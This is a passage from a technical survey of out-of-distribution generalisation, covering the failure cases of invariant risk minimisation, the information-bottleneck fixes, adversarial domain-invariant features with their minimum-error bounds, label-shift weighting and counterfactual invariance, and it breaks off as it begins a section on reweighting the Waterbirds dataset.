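The relaxation causes the two-bit failure, since the two-level problem finds the right rule. But Kamath and colleagues also built a case in which solving the two-level problem gives the wrong rule, even with unlimited data and training environments from which every invariance can be correctly identified.

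This model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, which each take the values −1, 0 and +1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. How the label depends on both inputs together changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use either input but not both. X₁ is zero with probability 1/3, and X₂ is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θₑ, where θₑ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. When X₂ is zero, knowing X₂ alone does not help predict the label.

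The loss is 0.47 for the rule based on X₁ and 0.47 + 0.09θₑ for the rule based on X₂. If θₑ is negative throughout training, IRM chooses the X₂ rule, whose loss is slightly lower (0.461 at θₑ = −0.1). In a new environment with θₑ near 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero and its rule's loss rises to 0.5, the same as for always predicting zero, while the loss of the X₁ rule stays at 0.47.

A stable relation between feature and label does not guarantee a stable risk, because the feature's distribution can change. Requiring the joint distribution of label and features to match across environments would solve this problem, but no representation can meet that requirement if label proportions differ between environments.

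Sampling noise is a problem for the exact principle too, because a strict constraint would probably reject every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues suggested allowing a little slack in the constraint for each environment, but had no practical way to do this with an unrestricted classifier.

### Gaussian features and the number of environments

Two environments are enough for the two-bit model, which has only one spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied what happens with many. Their model first draws a label and then two groups of hidden features:

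Y = +1 with probability η, and −1 otherwise

C ~ Gaussian(Y·μ_c, σ_c²)

S ~ Gaussian(Y·μₑ, σₑ²)

X = f(C, S)

C has d_c dimensions and S has d_e, and within each group the noise is independent across dimensions with the same variance. Only the mean μₑ and variance σₑ² of the spurious features change between environments. The model's only input is X, from which C and S can in principle be recovered. We assume for now that f and the representation are linear.

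For any unit vector p, the log-odds of the label given the projection p·S are linear in p·S, with slope 2p·μₑ/σₑ². If this slope is the same in every environment, the same classifier on p·S is optimal in all of them, so this spurious feature passes the invariance test even though the distribution of S changes.

Two spurious features and two environments are enough for an example. Let the means be (2, 1) and (1, 2), with all variances equal to 1. Each feature fails the test on its own, because its slope is 4 in one environment and 2 in the other. Their sum passes, because both pairs of means add up to 3. Suppose there is also one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and that the two labels are equally common. The accuracies are then:

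| Features used | Training environments | Both spurious means reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of spurious features | 98% | 2% |
| Invariant feature and sum | 99% | 7% |

All three rows satisfy the IRM constraint exactly. IRM then minimises the training risk, which leads it to the last row.

A third environment with means (2, 2) would prevent this, because those means add up to 4, and it would also rule out every other combination. When the variances are equal, a representation can keep a direction of S only if the difference between any two environment means has zero projection onto it. E environments give at most E − 1 independent differences, and each one removes one direction, so removing all d_e directions takes at least d_e + 1 environments.

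Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the same count holds for unequal variances. If E is greater than d_e, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint and has a non-zero classifier ignores S, except at parameter values that have probability zero under any continuous distribution. If E is at most d_e and the means are linearly independent, some representation keeps d_e + 1 − E spurious directions, satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

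This result is sharper than the linear guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues. With three invariant and six spurious features, their theorem requires ten environments if the representation has rank three, compared with seven here. Their theorem also does not cover what happens with too few environments, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM's optimum then uses spurious features.

The reliance on those features can also be heavy. A predictor can satisfy the constraint, ignore C altogether and still beat the best invariant predictor in training, as the second row of the table shows. In simulations with randomly drawn means and a spurious variance of 1, this remained possible until the number of environments reached roughly d_e − d_c. For images, d_e is presumably far larger than d_c, so nearly as many environments would be needed as there are spurious dimensions.

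An experiment with three invariant and six spurious features agreed with the theory. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. In five runs, IRM performed like ERM with up to about six environments, and its accuracy collapsed as ERM's did when the means changed sign. It occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six environments, and came close to the best invariant predictor with more. Training was unstable and often returned the ERM solution until Rosenfeld and colleagues carefully tuned the penalty strength and learning rate.

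### A nonlinear predictor that looks invariant

If f and the representation can be nonlinear, counting dimensions no longer gives a guarantee. For any number of training environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that is almost indistinguishable from the best invariant one during training but behaves like ERM in most new environments.

The construction relies on the fact that nearly all points drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from the mean. A ball centred on the mean, with a radius slightly larger than that distance, contains almost all the data with a given label from a given environment. The construction places one such ball around μₑ and another around −μₑ for each training environment. If the spurious features S fall inside any ball, the representation outputs C and replaces S with zeros. Otherwise it outputs both C and S. The classifier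 on top is the one that ERM would learn from C and S.

With 100 spurious dimensions, a variance of 1 and ten training environments, points lie about 10 units from their mean, and balls of radius 14.1 around the means miss fewer than 4 training points in a million. Inside the balls, the predictor is identical to the best invariant predictor. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of the missed fraction, so here it is tiny. On the missed points, the predictor will often have a lower risk than the invariant one because it also uses S, so it may have a lower IRMv1 objective. A training set of ordinary size would contain no missed points, so the two predictors would have identical training losses.

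Suppose that a new environment's mean is 18 units from the centre of every ball. At most about 0.1% of its data can then fall inside the balls, and the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM on the rest. Training means drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 would typically be about 14 units apart, so this shift is not extreme. If the training environments resemble one another, and the new environment reverses their correlations strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus the fraction of data inside the balls.

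Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that this solution exists, but did not show that gradient descent finds it. The representation is also contrived, since its definition depends on where the training data lie. Kamath and colleagues point out that it works only because the environments barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. In a talk on the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that limiting the representation's complexity might help.

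The two-bit model is a counterexample to their further argument that ERM would generalise as well as IRM if the training environments covered the space of features. At α = 0.25, all four combinations of shape and colour occur in training, but ERM still fails when colour's correlation with the label reverses, while two-level IRM does not. The nonlinear result is therefore a strong reason to distrust IRM in environments far from the training data, but not in those where familiar inputs only become more or less common.

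### When the invariant features settle the label

Both models so far have a spurious feature that adds information about the label even when the invariant features are known. Many real tasks may lack this property. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish two cases:

- Invariant features are **fully informative** if, in every environment, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known: Y ⊥ X | φ*(X), where φ* extracts the invariant features.
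- They are **partially informative** if the rest of the input does add something in at least one environment.

In the original coloured digits, shape only partly predicts the label. Colour depends on the final label, after the noise is added, so it carries some information about the noise. If a 7 has the colour that usually goes with small digits, its label has probably been flipped (with probability 75% in the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time). In photographs labelled by people, the background usually adds no such information. Someone who labels a cow looks at the animal, so the grass helps predict the label only when the picture is too blurred to show the animal clearly.

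When shape fully determines the label, as in the cow and camel table, a representation that keeps both shape and background satisfies the IRM constraint, because the background adds no information about the label in any environment once the shape is known. Toyota and Fukumizu require that at least two labels be possible for each shape, but this alone does not solve the problem, because the label noise might be unrelated to the background, as when a labeller randomly presses the wrong key.

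In a two-dimensional example from Ahuja and colleagues, shape is 1 for one animal and 0 for the other, and determines the label. The background is also 0 or 1 and usually matches the shape, but how often depends on the environment. A linear classifier gives weights to shape and background and compares the weighted sum with half the total of the weights. It makes no mistakes as long as the weight on shape is larger than the absolute weight on the background, so weights of 1 and 0.9 work as well as 1 and 0. If the aim is to minimise the number of mistakes, every such classifier satisfies the IRM constraint, because no classifier can make fewer than zero. Even with infinitely many environments of this kind, IRM would not force the weight on the background to be zero.

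Whether this causes errors depends on the pictures the classifier is given later. With weights of 1 for shape and 0.9 for background, the threshold is 0.95, and the classifier gets all four combinations of 0s and 1s right. But if a new background has the value −1, a picture with shape 1 scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the classifier gets it wrong.

### Support overlap

Ahuja and colleagues turned this into a condition on the *support* of the features, the set of values they can take. Their theorems cover the case where the classifier is linear and the invariant features are fully informative, stay within a bounded region in training, and have a gap between the two classes. How often each value occurs may change freely between environments.

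| What new environments may contain | Result |
|---|---|
| New values of the invariant features | No deterministic algorithm can guarantee success |
| Familiar invariant features, but new values of the spurious features | ERM and IRM both fail |
| Only combinations of invariant and spurious features that occurred in training | ERM and IRM both succeed |

The first row follows from geometry. If there is a gap between cows and camels, many slightly different lines separate them, and the training data do not determine which is the true boundary. Some animals that never appeared in training lie between two of these lines, and any algorithm may have chosen the wrong one. Regression avoids this problem because its numerical targets determine the slope of a line, whereas class labels show only which side of the line each example is on. The linear guarantee for regression therefore needed no restriction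 on the range of the features.

In the last row, a classifier may use spurious features without harm, because it is correct on every combination of feature values that can occur. The condition resembles the overlap between label and background that independence within each label requires, but is stricter because it covers every combination of feature values.

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that a weaker requirement on the invariant features is sufficient. Every linear classifier of those features that is optimal in training must remain optimal in the new environment. New animals cause no problem as long as they fall outside the region where the boundaries of these classifiers disagree.

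### The information bottleneck as a repair

The difficult case is the middle row, where the animals are familiar but the backgrounds are new. Invariance doesn't exclude the background, so Ahuja and colleagues added a second criterion, the *information bottleneck*. It favours the representation that keeps the least information about the input while still predicting the label well.

In the two-dimensional example with 90% agreement, shape alone carries 1 bit of information. Shape and background together carry 1.47 bits, because shape does not fully determine the background. Background alone also carries 1 bit but does not predict the label perfectly. The bottleneck therefore selects shape, which predicts the label perfectly with less information than the two together.

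On its own, the bottleneck can go wrong when the invariant features are only partially informative. Suppose that the label depends on two invariant bits and some noise, and that a single spurious bit predicts it more accurately in training. The spurious bit is then both the simpler and the better predictor, and only the invariance constraint rules it out. The combined method, IB-IRM, therefore looks for the predictor with the lowest entropy among those that satisfy the constraint and have a low enough risk. In practice it minimises

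Σₑ [R^e(φ) + λ·(∂R^e(w·φ)/∂w at w = 1.0)² + γ·Var(φ)],

where γ is the strength of the bottleneck. Variance replaces entropy because entropy is hard to optimise, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all continuous distributions with a given variance. Penalising variance thus lowers an upper bound on entropy.

Ahuja and colleagues proved that IB-IRM succeeds in two settings. The first is linear classification where the invariant features are fully informative and stay within their training support, and each spurious feature is a linear function of them plus noise. ERM and IRM fail in this setting, but ERM with the bottleneck alone (IB-ERM) also succeeds. The second is linear regression with partially informative invariant features and enough environments, where IRM also succeeds but ERM and IB-ERM fail.

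The bottleneck also speeds up training. Without it, gradient descent in the two-dimensional example eventually stops using the background, but very slowly, as Nagarajan and colleagues had found. With 90% agreement and γ = 0.58, by the time IB-ERM has reduced the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight to a thousandth, ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09.

The experiments were less clear-cut than the theorems. The table shows average error rates on two synthetic classification tasks.

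| Task | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully informative | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Partially informative | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Partially informative | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck solved the fully informative task, and the IRM penalty helped on the partially informative one once there were six environments. But IB-IRM, which should handle both, lost almost all of its advantage on the fully informative task when the number of environments rose from three to six. Ahuja and colleagues attribute a similar weakness on a photograph dataset to poor tuning. This is plausible, because the method has two penalty strengths to tune and no data from the test environment to tune them on.

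### When the bottleneck discards the wrong feature

The repair assumes that the spurious feature is the one that adds information. Deng and Jia reversed this assumption. In one of their examples, the invariant feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and its sign determines the label. Depending on the label, the spurious feature is −1 or +1 in one training environment and −0.5 or +0.5 in the other.

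Both features predict the label perfectly in training. The invariant feature carries log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits and the spurious one 1 bit, so the bottleneck keeps the spurious feature and discards the invariant one. In the test environment the spurious feature changes sign, so the classifier gets every example wrong. A nonlinear representation could reduce the invariant feature to its sign, which also carries 1 bit, but the bottleneck would then favour neither feature.

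Deng and Jia proved that the same thing happens whenever a linear boundary on the spurious features separates the labels across all the training environments and these features have lower entropy than the invariant ones. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which assumed that spurious features are noisier versions of the invariant ones. Neither assumption is easy to check on real images. A plain green background may well be simpler than the shape of a cow, and labels become easier to separate as the number of spurious dimensions grows. In one version of the model, Deng and Jia found that separation is likely if the number of environments is less than half the number of spurious dimensions.

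Suppose the spurious feature separates the labels perfectly, so that every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. No criterion based on prediction and simplicity can then distinguish the animal from the background without extra information. Deng and Jia's method gets this information from a person. It extracts features with IB-ERM, changes those features drastically in one example, and has the person label the altered examples. If the label stays the same, the features were spurious, so the method removes them and starts again. It can work with a single environment.

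On coloured digits built with the original flip rates, this method reached 60% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 44% for IB-IRM, 20% for IRM and 10% for ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues had reported 67% for IRM with the same flip rates, so these comparisons evidently depend heavily on architecture and tuning. The method also needs altered inputs that a person can still recognise, and these are easier to produce in a linear model than for photographs.

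### When ordinary training does as well

Whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative also helps to predict when IRM is worth using. If they are fully informative, the average label given the whole input is the same in every environment (*covariate shift*), and ERM and IRM have the same ideal solution. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared how much data each method needs to reach that solution.

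They assume a finite set of |H| candidate predictors that includes the ideal one, and environments that all have the same support. L bounds the loss on one example, and L′ bounds the derivative used in the penalty. To come within ν of the lowest possible risk with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for ERM to have more than

(8L²/ν²)·ln(2|H|/δ)

examples. For a version of IRM that allows the penalty to be as large as ε, it is enough to have more than the larger of

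(8L²/ν²)·ln(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·ln(2/δ).

With a million candidates, L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. For a large set of candidates, the bounds differ only by (8L²/ν²)·ln 2, which is about 550 examples here. Both are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, and they give no reason to prefer either method.

But if the spurious feature is an effect of the label, or if a hidden variable influences both that feature and the noise in the label, ERM converges to the wrong predictor however much data it has. For linear models with sufficiently varied environments, Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM comes within √ε of the right coefficients, with high probability, once it has more than (16L′⁴/ε²)·ln(2|H|/δ) examples. They extended the result to polynomials of degree p, but the number of environments must then grow like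 nᵖ for n input variables. For a quadratic model with 100 inputs, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

Tests on variants of the coloured digits, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples, followed this pattern. IRM had a much lower test error than ERM on the original version, where the label influences the colour. When the colour instead followed the noise that had corrupted the label, IRM's error of 0.45 was lower than ERM's 0.7 but close to that of random guessing.

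In the covariate-shift version, the labels had no added noise, and the correlation with colour came from keeping some combinations of digit and colour more often than others. ERM and IRM performed alike, and both did poorly in the test environment. This is compatible with the sample-size bounds, which limit the average risk in training. Colour and label disagreed in about 15% of the training images but in 90% of the test images. A model that is wrong on only 1% of the training distribution, with all its mistakes among the images where colour and label disagree, would be wrong on 6% of the test images. A model that used only colour would be wrong on about 15% of the training images and 90% of the test images.

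## Two groups with different label proportions: the cost of full independence

Invariant risk minimisation only compares environments, so a spurious feature can survive when the environments are too few or too similar. If the data include the background of every picture, or the environment it came from, a more direct approach is to train the representation to contain no information about the background. This is full independence, φ(X) ⊥ S. When the share of cows differs between backgrounds, full independence imposes a minimum error rate that more data or a larger network cannot reduce.

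### Training against a domain classifier

The best-known way to enforce full independence comes from domain adaptation, where a model has labelled examples from one environment (the source domain) but only unlabelled ones from another (the target domain). Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a network from three parts. An encoder computes the features φ(X), a label predictor works on those features, and a domain classifier guesses from the same features which domain an example came from. The objective is

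L_label − λ·L_domain.

The encoder and label predictor minimise the training objective, while the domain classifier maximises it by reducing its own loss. The encoder therefore learns features that predict the label but make the domain hard to guess.

Ordinary gradient descent can train all three parts at once, with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the encoder is trained to make the domain harder to guess. If training succeeds completely, the domain classifier does no better than chance.

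The method is based on an older bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Apart from sampling error, the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the two feature distributions, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Adversarial training reduces the first two, but it provides no way to measure the third, which depends on the missing target labels.

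In a small demonstration, Ganin and colleagues generated two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each, one per label, and rotated a fresh copy by 35 degrees to make the target domain. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while an adversarial network classified them all correctly. But each label made up half of both domains, so matching the domains did not interfere with separating the labels.

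If grass and sand are the two domains in the cow and camel table, a domain classifier that knows only the animal can guess the background with 90% accuracy. The objective therefore penalises the encoder for identifying the animal. If labels are available on both backgrounds and both losses are average cross-entropies, features that identify the animal perfectly give a label loss of 0 and a domain loss of 0.325. Constant features give 0.693 for both, so they score better once λ exceeds 0.693/(0.693 − 0.325), or about 1.9.

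### A minimum error rate

The conflict doesn't depend on how the model is trained. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of cows in two groups of pictures, and let r be the share that the model calls "cow", which full independence requires to be the same in both groups. If a share p₀ are cows and the model calls a share r "cow", it must be wrong on at least |p₀ − r| of that group. The same holds for the other group, so

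error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a representation is fully independent of group membership, the two groups' error rates under any classifier that uses it sum to at least the difference in their label proportions. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half that difference.

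A special case shows how the cost grows with the strength of the correlation. It is a direct consequence of the theorem, not a result from Zhao and Gordon's paper. Take two groups of equal size and a balanced label that agrees with the spurious feature in a share q of each group. The label proportions are then q and 1 − q, which differ by |2q − 1|. The average error is half the sum of the two error rates, so

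average error ≥ |q − 1/2|.

The minimum error rate for a classifier whose output is independent of the background is zero when q = 0.5 and 40% when q = 0.9, the value in the table. At q = 0.9, such a classifier must get at least 400 of the 1,000 pictures wrong, although all of them can be classified correctly from the animal's shape and the background rule gets only 100 wrong.

Reaching an error rate of 40% also requires information about the background. One way to reach it is to label half the pictures on each background "cow". The model then mislabels 200 of the 450 cows on grass and 200 of the 450 camels on sand, so the type of mistake depends on the background. A classifier that uses only shape cannot do this. Its output can be independent of the background only if it is also independent of the animal, which gives an error rate of 50%. Full independence therefore either removes the useful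 feature or favours a model that uses the spurious one.

If the groups differ in size, the minimum average error is the smaller group's share of the data times |p₀ − p₁|. If cows appear in 90% of 900 pictures on grass and 10% of 100 pictures on sand, this is only 8%. But a model that achieves it labels 90% of each group "cow", makes no mistakes on grass and is wrong on 80% of the pictures on sand.

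Partial independence requires less error. If the model labels shares r₀ and r₁ of the two groups "cow", Zhao and Gordon showed that the groups' error rates sum to at least |p₀ − p₁| − |r₀ − r₁|. In the table, reducing the gap between these shares from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore means an average error of at least 20% across the two groups.

Their experiment on real data shows a milder effect. They predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. Without a domain classifier (here one that guesses sex), the model's rates of positive predictions differed by 18.9 percentage points between men and women, and its overall error was 15.7%. Adversarial training with λ = 5 reduced the gap to 3.2 points and raised the error only to 16.6%. With λ = 50, the gap shrank only slightly more, to 2.8 points, but the error rose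 to 20.1%. The theorem's limit matters most when a model would otherwise be almost perfect. It constrains this model little, because exact independence requires the error rates for men and women to sum to at least 19.7%, and the ordinary model's already summed to 27.5%.

### The Jensen–Shannon bound

For domain adaptation, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound that also covers features whose distributions match only approximately. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of P from M and of Q from M. With base-2 logarithms it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Its square root, d_JS, is a true distance, so the triangle inequality applies.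 The bound is

error_source + error_target ≥ ½·[d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]²,

where d_JS(labels) compares the label proportions of the two domains, d_JS(features) compares their feature distributions, and the first distance must be at least as large as the second.

In the table, the label proportions are 90/10 on grass and 10/90 on sand, and their average is 50/50. The divergence between the two label distributions is 0.531. If the feature distributions match exactly, the error rates on the two groups sum to at least 0.266, so their average is at least 13%. The elementary argument gives a higher lower bound of 40% on the average error.

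| Agreement q | Minimum average error, elementary | Minimum average error, Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% |

The Jensen–Shannon version is weaker here, but it uses the quantity that adversarial training reduces. For domains of equal size, the lowest loss any domain classifier can reach is ln 2 times one minus the divergence of the features. For the table, this loss is the 0.325 calculated above. If training stops when the features still have a divergence of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum average error falls from 13% to about 4%. Zhao and Gordon also give a version for approximate matching that replaces the Jensen–Shannon distance with total variation (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event). On these numbers, it again gives a stronger bound, of at least 21%.

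Equal label proportions remove the minimum error but do not guarantee low error. Zhao and colleagues give an example on a line, with source points spread evenly between −1 and 0 and target points between 1 and 2. The label is 1 in the right half of the source and the left half of the target, so a classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect. An encoder that adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1. The features are then fully independent of the domain, but every feature value has opposite labels in the two domains. The error rates of any classifier on these features sum to exactly 1, so reducing the error on the source increases it equally on the target. Both lower bounds are zero here because each label makes up half of each domain.

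Zhao and colleagues ran adversarial training between three collections of digit images with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The lower bound could explain this, but so could misaligned features like those in the example.

### Matching the label proportions

One reply is to keep the domain classifier but correct the label proportions before it compares the domains. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) assume *generalised label shift*, meaning that some representation has the same distribution in both domains among examples that share a label. This is independence within each label, with the domain as the nuisance. The older label-shift assumption requires the same of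 the raw inputs, which is unrealistic if, say, one domain contains drawings and the other photographs. A perfect classifier's output always satisfies the generalised version.

Under this assumption, the two feature distributions differ only because the labels occur in different proportions. The method gives each source example with label y the weight

w_y = P_target(y)/P_source(y)

and trains the domain classifier to distinguish the weighted source from the target. Features that identify the animal then no longer reveal the domain.

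The target labels are unknown, but the classifier's error pattern is enough to estimate the weights. Suppose that the labelled source is the grass pictures, 90% of them cows, and the unlabelled target is the sand pictures, 10% of them cows. The classifier recognises either animal 80% of the time in both. On sand it will call 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of the pictures "cow". On grass, correctly recognised cows make up 72% of all pictures and camels mistaken for cows 2%, while cows mistaken for camels make up 18% and correctly recognised camels 8%. The weights must therefore satisfy

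0.72·w_cow + 0.02·w_camel = 0.26

0.18·w_cow + 0.08·w_camel = 0.74,

which gives w_cow = 1/9 and w_camel = 9. These are the true ratios, 0.1/0.9 and 0.9/0.1. They also show the method's dependence on overlap, since 50 camels on grass must stand in for 450 on sand, and with no camels on grass the weight would not exist.

With finite data, solving such equations exactly can be unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the non-negative weights that fit best and update them after every pass through the data. This is somewhat circular, because the weights are correct if generalised label shift holds for the current features, and training with those weights is supposed to give the features that property. The theory doesn't guarantee that the weights converge to their true values, and in the experiments they got closer but didn't quite reach them.

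If the assumption holds, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the highest source error rate for any label. A classifier that correctly identifies at least 95% of each animal on grass would then have a combined error of at most 10%, compared with at least 80% under full independence.

Tests on handwritten digits support the diagnosis. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent, first for the original datasets and then after removing 70% of the source examples for half of the digits. The weights are the true ones.

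| Training | Original proportions | Skewed source |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Adversarial, unweighted | 93.2 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial, label loss weighted | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial, domain loss weighted | 95.3 | 94.4 |
| Adversarial, both weighted | 95.3 | 94.5 |

Skewing the source lowered the unweighted method's accuracy by ten points, but the drop was less than one point when only the domain loss was weighted. Weighting the label loss made little difference, so the drop came from forcing unequal mixtures of digits to match. With estimated weights, accuracy on the skewed source was still 9.3 points higher than without weighting. On 100 further digit tasks with different sets of classes, the weighted method beat the unweighted one every time, by 6.6 points on average, and the gain grew with the divergence between the label proportions. All these accuracies are the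 highest reached on the test data during training, and that peak can't be identified without target labels. Reporting it probably helps the unweighted method most, because its accuracy falls as training continues.

*Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) connects such weights to invariant risk minimisation. Its bound on the target error has one term for mismatched features and another for mismatched labelling. Without weights, both terms can be zero only if features and labels have the same joint distribution in the two domains, which is impossible when label proportions differ. With weights that depend on the features, both can be zero if the average label at each feature value is the same in the two domains, which is the condition that invariant risk minimisation imposes for squared error.

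These methods are all designed for cases where the target labels are missing. If both the label and the nuisance variable are recorded, weighting the examples can make the two independent directly, as in the next case, which involves birds and their backgrounds.

### Independence within each label

The other solution is to require independence only within each class. When labels are available in both groups, the domain classifier can compare cows only with cows and camels only with camels. The perfect classifier meets this requirement whatever the label proportions, so the |q − 1/2| limit no longer applies. The features may still carry information about the background, but no more than the type of animal does.

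For an imperfect classifier, this condition conflicts with another kind of invariance. Zhao and Gordon cite Chouldechova's proof that if label proportions differ between two groups, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can have both the same error rates for each label and the same reliability for each prediction in the two groups. Equal error rates correspond to independence within each label, and equal reliability means that the label is independent of the group given the output. Real models are imperfect, so they cannot satisfy both conditions in this case, and choosing between them requires a reason from outside the data.

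### How the causal direction decides

Veitch and colleagues take that reason from the process that produced the data. They require that changing only the nuisance should not change the prediction, and they call this *counterfactual invariance*. A predictor f satisfies it if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′, where X(s) is the input as it would have been had the nuisance been s. Ordinary data contain only one version of each example, so nobody can check this directly, but it implies an independence condition that can be tested with such data.

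**The label causes the input.** Wang and Veitch give the example of a model that screens photographs of the retina for a complication of diabetes. The disease damages blood vessels, and this shows in the photograph. Room lighting also affects the photograph, but it does not affect the disease. Lighting and disease may still be correlated, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients who see poorly.

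An invariant predictor uses only features that the lighting doesn't affect, such as damaged vessels. Among patients with the disease, the damage gives no information about the lighting, and the same is true among healthy patients, so independence within each label is the right condition. Across all patients, damage does predict the lighting, because sick patients are more often photographed in lit rooms. If 30% of patients photographed with the light on had the disease, and 10% of the others did, full independence would force the error rates in the two lighting groups to sum to at least 20 percentage points, even for a model that could otherwise classify every photograph correctly.

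**The input causes the label.** In Veitch and colleagues' product-review example, the model has to predict helpfulness votes without using the sentiment of the text. A simplified version shows why the condition changes. Half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half come from products with upbeat customers, who write positive reviews and mark every review as helpful. The other half come from products whose customers write negative reviews and mark only detailed ones as helpful.

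Detail is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it satisfies full independence. But among the reviews voted helpful, all the negative ones are detailed and only half of the positive ones are. A penalty for dependence within each label would therefore discourage the model from using detail, the feature it should use. Predicting from detail alone is wrong for 25% of reviews, the brief positive ones that were voted helpful. The elementary limit is also 25%, because all the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are helpful. Full independence leads to the same error as before, but here the error comes from ignoring sentiment, and any predictor based only on detail has at least this much error.

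The causal direction does not always determine which kind of independence to require. If text causes votes, but the link between sentiment and votes comes from how the reviews were selected and not from a hidden common cause, Veitch and colleagues derive independence within each label instead of full independence. This also requires the link to be purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text adds nothing about the label once sentiment and the part of the text that sentiment does not affect are known.

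They tested both penalties with Google's language model BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In the training data, sentiment agreed with the label in 30% of examples, so a model that met exact full independence would have an average error of at least 20%. For helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, the full-independence penalty gave the best accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and label changed. Without a penalty, the model did worse than chance once sentiment agreed with the label in 80% of examples.

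Independence within each label worked better for predicting whether a product carried the tag "Clothing", a task where the label causes the text. The full-independence penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. A possible reason, illustrated by the cow and camel table, is that a model can use the nuisance to cancel a correlation between its output and the nuisance. Results were similar on sentence pairs that people had written to fit a given label. The within-label penalty substantially raised accuracy in the worst group, and the full-independence penalty did not improve it.

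Wang and Veitch extended the analysis to data that record the environment E but not the nuisance S. The same two conditions follow for the same two causal directions, with E in place of S. In a third structure, the input contains both causes and effects of the label, as when medical tests cover both the causes and the symptoms of a disease. The right condition there is Y ⊥ E | φ(X), the one behind invariant risk minimisation.

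Wang and Veitch class the coloured digits as a task in which the label causes the input, so invariant risk minimisation suits it only if every environment has the same label proportions. In a simplified version of the task, changing those proportions was enough to make the method fail. Weighting the examples so that the proportions match across environments removes this problem, and Wang and Veitch report that users of the method often do this without mentioning it.

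Even the right condition does not always ensure reliable predictions in a new environment. When the label causes the input, an invariant predictor's error rate for each label stays the same, so its overall risk changes only with the label proportions. When the input causes the label, a hidden common cause can also change how the invariant feature relates to the label. If 90% of the products in the review example had upbeat customers, brief reviews would be voted helpful 90% of the time instead of 50%, and predicting from detail would be wrong for 45% of reviews. Veitch and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee by assuming the hidden cause and the text have separate, additive effects on the label.

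## Birds and backgrounds: reweighting data until label and nuisance are independent

When the data record both label and nuisance, weighting the examples can remove the correlation that makes full independence costly.

The standard test for this approach is Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes a training set in which 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, and a test set balanced across all four combinations of bird and background. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations.

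*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed nuisance-randomised distillation, which first makes the nuisance independent of the label and then learns a representation from the resulting data.

### Deriving the weights

Puli and colleagues assume that all environments have the form

p_D(y, s, x) = p(y)·p_D(s | y)·p(x | y, s),

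where y is the label, s the nuisance and x the input. Only the middle factor, how often each background goes with each label, differs between environments D. The *nuisance-randomised distribution* makes s independent of y and leaves the rest alone:

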